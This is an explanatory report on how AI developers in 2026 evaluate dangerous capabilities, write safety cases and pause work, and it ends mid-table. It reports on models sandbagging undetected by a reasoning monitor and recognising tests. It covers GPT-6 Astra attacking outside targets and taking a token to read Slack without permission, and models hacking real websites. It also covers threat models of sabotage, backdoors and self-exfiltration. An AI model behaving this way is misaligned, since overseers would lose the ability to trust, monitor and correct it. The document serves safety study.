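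Ruling out a capability level because of a low score assumes that the tested skill is necessary for that level and that the score reflects what the model can do. Astra scored below the cut-off on the test of errors in published procedures, which on a strict reading was enough to rule out the High level, but OpenAI gave more weight to the three other tests. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* calls for "a holistic judgment", which includes how sound each test's method is (OpenAI). This makes the verdict less vulnerable to one bad test but gives the company more discretion.

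OpenAI treats any measured ability as a lower bound. More training, longer runs or different scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps) might bring out more ability, so a low score rules out a danger only if testers have good reason to think they got close to the model's best performance.

Giving a model more attempts can greatly raise its measured success rate. Suppose a model solves a hacking task 10% of the time. With ten independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. An attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked, so the 65% figure is closer to the real danger than the 10% a tester would report after allowing one attempt.

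### How much a clean record proves

Developers often report that a model did something harmful in none of their tests. How reassuring this is depends on the number of tests. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that completes 20 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 14%, using a 95% upper confidence bound. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. Even a 1% rate would produce 10,000 failures if users ran a million similar tasks.

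The same formula applies when a model fails to do something dangerous. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, gave it seven "Elite" hacking challenges, and Astra solved none. If each challenge counts as one trial, the upper bound on Astra's success rate is about 35%, so these results don't rule out that it could solve a third of such challenges.

Real trials are often not independent. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for SRE-Bench, a test in which models work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI's older model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four attempts. If every attempt had an independent 55.9% chance of success, the model would have solved about 96% within four. Repeated attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, so 20 runs of a single task provide less evidence than one run each of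 20 different tasks.

The trials also have to resemble the situations that matter. Astra never attacked the decoy systems that OpenAI planted around its hardest hacking tasks, but the test involved only two kinds of decoy in one unusual setting. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to explain that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

### The assessment of GPT-6 Astra

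OpenAI assessed Astra's cybersecurity capabilities using public benchmarks, new private tests and experts. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal testing, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, at which a model can attack well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI announced this the next day, then spent more than three weeks gathering evidence.

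Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the fix, and must turn the flaw into a working attack. It receives full marks for a flaw if any of its five attempts lets it run code of its choice, so a model could fail four times out of five on every flaw and still score 100%. The test runs the JavaScript engine alone, without the other defences of a complete browser.

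OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the model's training data had included the answers or related material. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used it to break in. This success was poor evidence that Astra could exploit an unfamiliar flaw.

OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended (OpenAI). According to OpenAI's figures, reproduced by Penligent, Astra scored 39.0% on this set and Sol 11.5%. The drop from 100% does not by itself measure contamination, because OpenAI reports how often the model ran its own code on the new set, while the ExploitBench score rewards the best of five attempts. The comparison with Sol is more useful because it shows that Astra's advantage did not depend on old material.

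During this test, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks. Strictly speaking, this spoiled the measurement, since the task was to exploit known flaws, but it was direct evidence of the ability that the Critical threshold describes.

Other benchmarks gave similar results:

| Test | What the model has to do | Size | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws in several kinds of software into working attacks | 869 challenges | 42.4% | 30.3% |
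| SRE-Bench, four attempts | Work out what a program does without its source code | 262 program files | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software of the kind that helps isolate a model | 22 challenges | 45.5% | 4.5% |

SRE-Bench uses privately written programs to avoid contamination. In Sandbox Bench, Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets and Sol broke one, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. OpenAI reported the ExploitGym percentages on its launch page and noted that it ran the test without production safeguards. Testing without them is the right way to measure ability, though ordinary users would not get the same help.

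The expert tests matched the threshold's wording most closely. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard tools, and let it use up to 64 subordinate agents. They monitored it for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. This restriction matters because the threshold requires the model to work without human intervention, whereas security researchers normally guide their AI tools.

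Astra first attacked a widely used browser. After 29 hours it had a chain of attacks that escaped the browser's protective isolation and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the defences in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release. This took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find new flaws in a hardened operating system and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

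Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the company's main test, compared with 34 for Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This does not contradict OpenAI's experts, because one success is enough to show that a model has an ability, and failures elsewhere may come from harder targets or less effort to draw the ability out. But Irregular's finding is a reason to doubt that Astra can break into "many" hardened systems, which the threshold requires.

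On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. The benchmarks showed a large improvement, the new flaws reduced the worry about contamination, and the expert tests demonstrated the dangerous ability on two real products. OpenAI had no formula for deciding whether this was enough, so it had to use its judgment, and it took the more cautious reading.

OpenAI reached the opposite verdict on AI self-improvement. One test consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, equivalent to 32 bugs, which was below the cut-off for High. Astra did better than Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI points out that this does not show it can run training at the largest scale.

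### Tests that have become too easy

A test becomes saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. This is a serious problem for threshold decisions because developers rely on low scores to rule out dangerous capabilities, and they can't do that with a test that every new model passes.

OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests for this reason before assessing Astra, and it is considering retiring two of the biology tests described above. Flaws in a test can also make scores level off early. The automatic grader for SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws in JavaScript engines, often could not identify the true cause of a crash, which limited how high models could score. OpenAI improved the grading by having another AI agent check how the model had reached its answer.

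Automated research is harder for Anthropic to judge because the threshold depends on a model's effect on a whole company. In February 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* found that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were already saturated. By August, Anthropic had become less confident in its verdict because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

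Anthropic concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold. Benzinga (2026) reports that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but the company did not believe that AI had doubled its speed. METR agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

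Without useful test scores, Anthropic has to rely more on its staff's judgement. hugobowne's *Autonomy Threat Models* records that the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which outperformed the best humans on every task in Anthropic's automated research tests, included a survey of 18 people. Staff know how a model performs in real work, which a benchmark may miss. But 18 is a small sample, and the respondents work for the company that wants to use the model. Their answers are also easy to misread. In its February review, METR expected Anthropic to correct its report because one respondent had never directly given an answer that the report relied on.

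The choice of measure also affects how large an improvement appears. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, compares Claude Mythos 5 with Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of normal progress. On a test of whether models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. A developer that looked only at the general index could miss a large improvement in the ability the threshold is about.

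### Models that hold back or recognise a test

Weak elicitation is usually the testers' fault, but a model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To test whether it would notice sandbagging, OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI system checked Astra's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, though it had caught almost all of Sol's.

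The result removes one reason for trusting a low score. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. The result does not show that Astra underperforms by choice, because OpenAI had ordered it to do so.

Test results are also harder to interpret when a model detects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This matters most for tests of how a model tends to behave, since the model may act differently when it believes its actions have real effects. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra mentioned it in 50.6% of samples.

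Apollo's main result was that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it did not regard Astra's low rate as substantial evidence either way because Astra recognised the test so often.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult, fully simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake. The result is less worrying if it attacks only when it is right about this. But in earlier incidents,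 models from other companies attacked after wrongly deciding that parts of a real environment were simulated.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among its limitations and acknowledges that it may be more common than the company believes. thezvi argues that Anthropic still underestimates the problem, because a dangerously misaligned model would have the most reason to behave well in tests. The objection is strong, since counting how often a model mentions being tested misses the cases where it recognizes a test without saying so.

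These problems can bias a verdict in either direction. Contamination inflates scores, so it is more likely to cause a false alarm about a dangerous ability. Weak elicitation and sandbagging lower scores and can lead a developer to rule out a real danger.

### Simulating a release

OpenAI has tried to make its tests of behaviour more realistic by using real conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method, which OpenAI piloted with GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. The company takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes identifying information, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. Automated systems search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count instances of known kinds. After release, OpenAI makes the same counts in real use to check its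 predictions.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI predicted the frequency of 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as lying about tool use. It fixed these predictions before looking at the actual frequencies, although it had updated its method after the model's release.

Across the models studied, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The worst for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic and presents this as a web search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold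 underestimate. The method would still have discovered this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, so it may be better at finding new problems than at estimating how often they occur.

In the 13 cases where a behaviour's frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted the direction correctly in 7.

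Williams and colleagues also tried assuming that each behaviour would be as common in the new model as in the old one, and the simulation did less well against this much simpler method. It was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 behaviours and no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by at least half. Those cases matter most for a release decision, but a developer does not know beforehand which they will be.

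Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in how tools responded. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the simulation, though changes in what users ask for may be harder to predict.

Using real conversations also makes the test harder for a model to recognise. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge where conversations came from, the model labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones. It identified traditional tests almost every time.

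The resemblance was weaker when OpenAI simulated Astra's use as a coding agent inside the company. Another AI model imitated the tools and files so Astra could not damage real systems. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Over 54,218 tasks, a monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. These included taking a password-like token from a running service to read Slack messages without permission. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but Astra's greater awareness makes it less certain that the same gap would appear in real use. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

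Deployment simulation cannot replace tests for rare disasters. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happened once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one example. The method also provides little evidence about whether a model could build a weapon, since ordinary users seldom ask for that.

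### When developers run the tests

The timing of a test affects the verdict too. An early test can miss abilities that the model gains in later training. If the developer waits until just before release, its own staff may already have used a dangerous model for months. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for assessments throughout a model's life but requires a set of tests before deployment. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has also required a model to pass tests of its behaviour before staff can use it widely.

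Anthropic originally set a three-month interval between evaluations. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. Some of them lacked basic elicitation techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, which generates several answers and keeps the best. Anthropic had also replaced the tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy that named them, although it considered the policy ambiguous on this point. It judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

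The missing elicitation was more serious than the delay because testing a model without standard techniques can make it look safe when it is not. A three-day delay would rarely change a verdict. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and began to track such gaps systematically.

The October 2024 policy also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, on the grounds that the extra days had produced better tests and a tight deadline would encourage rushed elicitation. That is a fair argument, but the change let more time pass before anyone had to check for a dangerous ability. The policy also required testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which offered some protection if progress was fast.

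In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to center on regular Risk Reports. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) gives the interval between them as three to six months. In May, version 3.3 refined the rules for updates between reports when an individual model's risks change.

Even a new report is slightly out of date. Anthropic's 14 August report covered the situation up to 15 July, a gap that thezvi considers long at the current speed of progress. In less than four weeks, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out the Critical level for Astra to concluding that the model had reached it.

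## Safety cases, risk reports and the decision to proceed

Developers check a model against capability thresholds to judge how dangerous it could be without safeguards. Before anyone trains the model further, uses it or sells it, staff must also explain in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable, and someone with authority must agree.

### The documents

OpenAI records a model's test results in an internal Capabilities Report and the protections in an internal Safeguards Report. If the test results are unclear, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper research before deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold. The Safeguards Report has to match each way severe harm could occur with the protections against it, and list any gaps in the evidence. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead, though it may summarise or redact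 them. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and of the group's recommendation.

OpenAI used to assess safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. It abandoned this approach as flawed in 2025. A low score shows that the model refuses the testers' questions, but not how long the refusals would hold against someone determined to get round them. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately. It might measure how much effort red-teamers need to defeat it, or how quickly staff can block a new jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent).

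For each known way a malicious user could cause severe harm, OpenAI's Safeguards Report has to support at least one of three claims: users cannot get dangerous help from the model, monitors will catch malicious users in time, or only trustworthy people have access. Because one claim is enough, a case could depend on refusals alone or monitoring alone, with no backup if that argument is wrong.

A system card covers one model at its release, while Anthropic's Risk Reports also cover models the company does not plan to release. Without the Risk Reports, the public would have no regular safety document about a model such as Model 2. Anthropic also assesses single models between Risk Reports, as in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is part of a separate Anthropic series of more frequent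 reports on how models behave.

A safety case goes further than any of these reports of results because it must include a conclusion and connect each piece of evidence to it, which lets a critic look for the step that fails. A system card can present a hundred test results and leave readers to judge what they show together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that a safety case's argument must be defensible and must concern a particular setting in which people will use the system.

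| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report | OpenAI's staff | The Safety Advisory Group | Test results for major releases, sometimes summarised or redacted |
| Safeguards Report | OpenAI's staff | The Safety Advisory Group | Information about the safeguards, if the model is above the High threshold |
| System card | The developer | Customers, researchers and the public | The whole document |
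| Risk Report | Anthropic's staff | Anthropic's leadership, outside reviewers and the public | A version from which Anthropic may redact parts |
| Safety case for training | The team responsible for the training run | A dissenting colleague, senior leaders, the board's safety committee and auditors | Findings from investigations of serious incidents |

### Anthropic's argument about misaligned models

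The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is close to a safety case. An earlier attempt at the format, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report organises the argument into eight numbered claims and rates the risk one step higher, as "low".

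The argument concerns Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2. Anthropic considers eight ways in which a misaligned model with extensive access could help bring about a catastrophe. The model could:

- hold back effort across safety research, or sabotage particular safety projects
- plant backdoors in code, or poison training data, to help future misaligned models
- copy itself to outside computers, or keep running in secret inside Anthropic
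- undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments

Anthropic treats misalignment as a property of a model's computation in a given situation, and does not count honest mistakes as misalignment. A computation is misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's constitution for its models.

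The calculation begins with a formula that is true by definition. For each kind of misalignment,

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm it would do × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic applies this to three kinds of misalignment. The first is known misalignment, which it has reason to think its models have. The second is unknown misalignment that appears in a wide range of situations (pervasive), and the third is unknown misalignment that appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss (context-dependent).

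| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm it would do | Share that safeguards fail to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not estimated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Claim 4 combines chance and harm, and rates the product low | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

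Claims 7 and 8 deal with what the table leaves out. Anthropic argues that its eight routes cover the threats well enough, and that there is little risk that someone deliberately engineered the misalignment.

Most of the argument depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities that would let a model deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. The evidence is that Anthropic's models are poor at reasoning without writing it down, at keeping things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. If the claim is right, Anthropic can treat the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that there was none. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but points out that the evidence comes from evaluations, where a model with strong covert abilities might recognise the test and hide them.

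Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1% chance of pervasive misalignment, that it would do 100 units of harm, and that safeguards would miss half. The expected harm is 0.01 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.5 units. If Claim 1 is false and the models can hide from oversight, the chance of misalignment and the share that safeguards miss both rise, say to 10% and 90%, and the expected harm becomes 9 units. Someone who is 90% confident in Claim 1 should therefore expect 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.35 units, nearly three times the original estimate.

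A similar problem affects Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it with four arguments:

- Earlier Anthropic models did not show such misalignment.
- Researchers who deliberately trained models to be misaligned produced behaviour that was easy to notice.
- The way Anthropic trained these particular models probably did not produce it.
- Tests of the models' alignment did not find it.

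Anthropic judges that the first and last arguments each make such misalignment "unlikely", that the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely". Combining arguments this way is sound if they can fail independently. Four independent checks that each miss a problem one time in five would all miss it only one time in 625. But the arguments from the record of earlier models and from the alignment tests both depend on a misaligned model revealing its misalignment, so a model good at hiding it could defeat both.

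Claim 5 is that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm. For most kinds of internal sabotage, Anthropic argues that a model would need many attempts, that many of these would happen where monitors could see them, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then respond. If monitors have an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt, they will catch at least one of 20 attempts about 99% of the time. This argument is weaker for a model that copies itself to outside computers, since one success may be irreversible. Anthropic handles such cases separately and argues that it would probably detect and stop them too.

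thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice, because it had already missed something similar. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. According to thezvi, Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review, which it began after events at OpenAI. That is strong evidence against assuming that Anthropic reviews whatever it records. It is weaker evidence about the monitoring of everyday internal use, which Anthropic describes separately.

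thezvi also rejects Claim 7, that the list of threats is sufficient. Anthropic prepared an answer to each of the eight routes, so its success against them says little about how it would cope with a route it had not foreseen. The definition of misalignment adds to the difficulty. In thezvi's view, much of the harm in the Hugging Face incident was incidental to what the models were trying to do, and a threat model that concentrates on intentional harm may miss such cases.

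Anthropic itself lists four limitations of the assessment. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, models might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than expected. Anthropic also asked Claude to review the assessment. According to thezvi, Claude raised the concern that training might have taught the models to do well on the alignment tests without making them better aligned.

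Taken at face value, the claims imply that the risk from the eight routes is very low. Anthropic raised its rating to "low" because it was uncertain about the argument as a whole. thezvi disputes several of the steps but agrees with that rating. METR also reviewed the argument, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). However, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

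### OpenAI's safety cases for training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with any future regulation. Most discussion of safety cases concerns deployment, but OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply them earlier, to reinforcement learning.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, says the safety case must cover three kinds of protection. The first is training the model to behave as intended. People and automated systems review the training data, and AI agents look for exercises in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. Staff also track whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

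Containment must include several layers of security around the isolated environment where the model runs and the infrastructure that hosts it. Red-teamers attack these layers continuously. OpenAI must keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions so investigators can reconstruct what happened.

Monitoring must catch a high proportion of the known kinds of misbehaviour. Each priority alert has a deadline, and if nobody acknowledges it in time, the training run pauses automatically. This is a good default, because the run will still stop if the person alerted is asleep or busy. The pause only works if the monitor raises an alert, which is harder to guarantee for misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

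Once the team has written its case, another team member writes a dissent report pointing out any flaws in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, any one of whom can veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately if someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability.

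At OpenAI, the leader responsible for a training run is also accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. After a serious incident, researchers must look for the cause by repeating parts of the training under changed conditions. Staff can request the original records and samples from the misaligned model. OpenAI must notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends. OpenAI was still introducing these practices internally when it published them.

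### How far they fall short of aviation and nuclear power

OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

Suppose an aircraft system must fail no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers cannot show this by testing alone, since they would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident. But they can calculate the risk from what they know about the parts. If two backup systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and nothing causes them to fail together, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion.

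AI developers cannot do this calculation because they have no reliable estimate of how often a model will misbehave and cannot assume that their safeguards fail independently. For example, a model that has learned to conceal its intentions could both pass an alignment test and evade a monitor that reads its reasoning. An airline can learn from thousands of flights by the same type of aircraft, but years of experience with one model may reveal little about a more capable successor.

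A supporter of AI safety cases can accept all this and still prefer a written argument to an unwritten one. The Anthropic example supports that view, since critics could see that much of the argument depends on Claim 1. But a board or regulator may assume that an AI safety case offers a similar level of assurance to an aviation safety case because the two share a name. OpenAI's dissent report should make that mistake less likely, at least inside the company, because decision-makers receive the strongest objections along with the case.

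### Who decides, and who can overrule them

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to release a model, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve for a year at a time, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can make decisions without the group's participation, and OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster", so the group cannot prevent a release.

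OpenAI's board may reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and demand information. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee can also delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns. This is a real check on the chief executive if the committee learns of a problem in time and is willing to use its power.

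The September guidelines give more power to individual objectors. According to 卜, the leaders who review a training run include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them, including the head of safety, can veto a run even if all the others want to continue. All the reviewers still work for OpenAI, and some are responsible for the research that a veto would delay.

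Anthropic's October 2024 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Before deploying a model, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust could not veto a deployment. Its influence came mainly from its power to choose some of the company's directors, eventually a majority.

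Anthropic has since changed its governance and review rules for Risk Reports so that the trust can request an outside review. thezvi notes that the trust did not request one in August 2026 and thinks it should next time. METR's review shows that outside scrutiny can happen without such a request, but a request from the trust would still be valuable because the executives whose judgement is under review would not be deciding whether to seek it.

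Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council review and approve the response plan. This gives them more power than an advisory role would, but the framework does not specify which council must approve a particular plan or what happens if two of them disagree.

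### Review before staff use a model

A review held just before public release comes too late to prevent harm during internal use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addresses this partly by setting requirements that depend on the type of danger. If a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, the company must have safeguards against misalignment before deploying it internally on a large scale. If a model reaches High in biology, the company must handle it securely during development, but needs safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. The difference makes sense because employees are unlikely to ask for help with a biological weapon, while a model skilled at hacking could disable the systems that monitor it.

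The framework also covers AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. The legal document that accompanies it, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, is narrower and covers internal use in only some cases, when the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. In practice OpenAI now goes further and reviews models before staff use them.

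Google DeepMind has also extended its reviews to internal use. In 2025, Flynn and colleagues wrote that the company would require a safety case before large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. It had previously required one only before an external launch.

The review before internal deployment is central to Anthropic's argument about misalignment because the company considers catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely to come from its own use of a model than from customers' use. Inside the company, a model may have access to research code and training data. Some uncertainty remains after a successful review, since context-dependent misalignment may appear only once the model has real work and access. thezvi therefore sees value in a pilot period of internal use, as long as Anthropic monitors it properly.

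### The pauses and delays of 2026

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held back work on their most capable models. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped all work in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then examined the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

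OpenAI used the time to strengthen isolation and extend its monitoring. It estimated that the monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. When the system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerted three teams. OpenAI expected them to pause the activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The September guidelines made the pause automatic, but only if nobody acknowledged the alert.

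The August decisions also tested the rule that OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. While investigating GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI continued training and evaluations that met the strictest security requirements and kept many others paused. The framework allowed this because OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. When it reached that conclusion, it also judged its safeguards sufficient, so the rule never led to a complete halt.

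In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But it announced the revision sixteen months later, only after it had begun to suspect that Astra had reached that level. The framework helped trigger extra security, but OpenAI had to work out much of its response during the emergency.

The next pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, even though the company had tightened isolation only weeks earlier. It has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The episode suggests that OpenAI is willing to stop work, but that it was wrong to judge its earlier containment adequate.

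During that pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had difficulty staying within authorised tasks. None of OpenAI's capability thresholds measures honesty or obedience, so a developer that checked only those could have missed the problem. Shelving a model because of test results is better evidence that OpenAI's reviews affect its decisions than a pause forced by an incident. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

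On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay did not follow an incident, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

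As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more powerful. This gives staff time to find problems before the model can influence its successors. The wait is longer than the three days Apollo Research had to test GPT-6 Astra, but it may be too short to find misalignment that appears only in unusual circumstances. It also applies only to capabilities research, so it does not by itself protect safety research, which is the target of two of the eight routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's Risk Report.

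*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents these measures as voluntary first steps towards legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development. Amodei considers a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Until such legislation exists, Anthropic's leaders decide how long the delay lasts and what evidence would justify ending it.

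## How developers look for weaknesses in their safeguards

The argument for releasing a dangerous model depends on its safeguards, so developers try to defeat them before anyone else does. A vulnerability assessment is a systematic search for weaknesses that would let someone get past a system's protections, and a judgement of how serious each one is. A weakness in ordinary software is often a specific mistake that a programmer can correct, but jailbreaks are harder to eliminate. OpenAI thinks some will probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and tries to make finding them slow and expensive.

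### What developers test, and who does the testing

A developer has to assess the model's behaviour, the safeguards around it, and the infrastructure that holds its weights, because any of these can fail while the others work. A model may agree to a harmful request that a filter then blocks, but the filter is useless if a thief copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

| What developers test | Who tests it | What usually counts as a pass |
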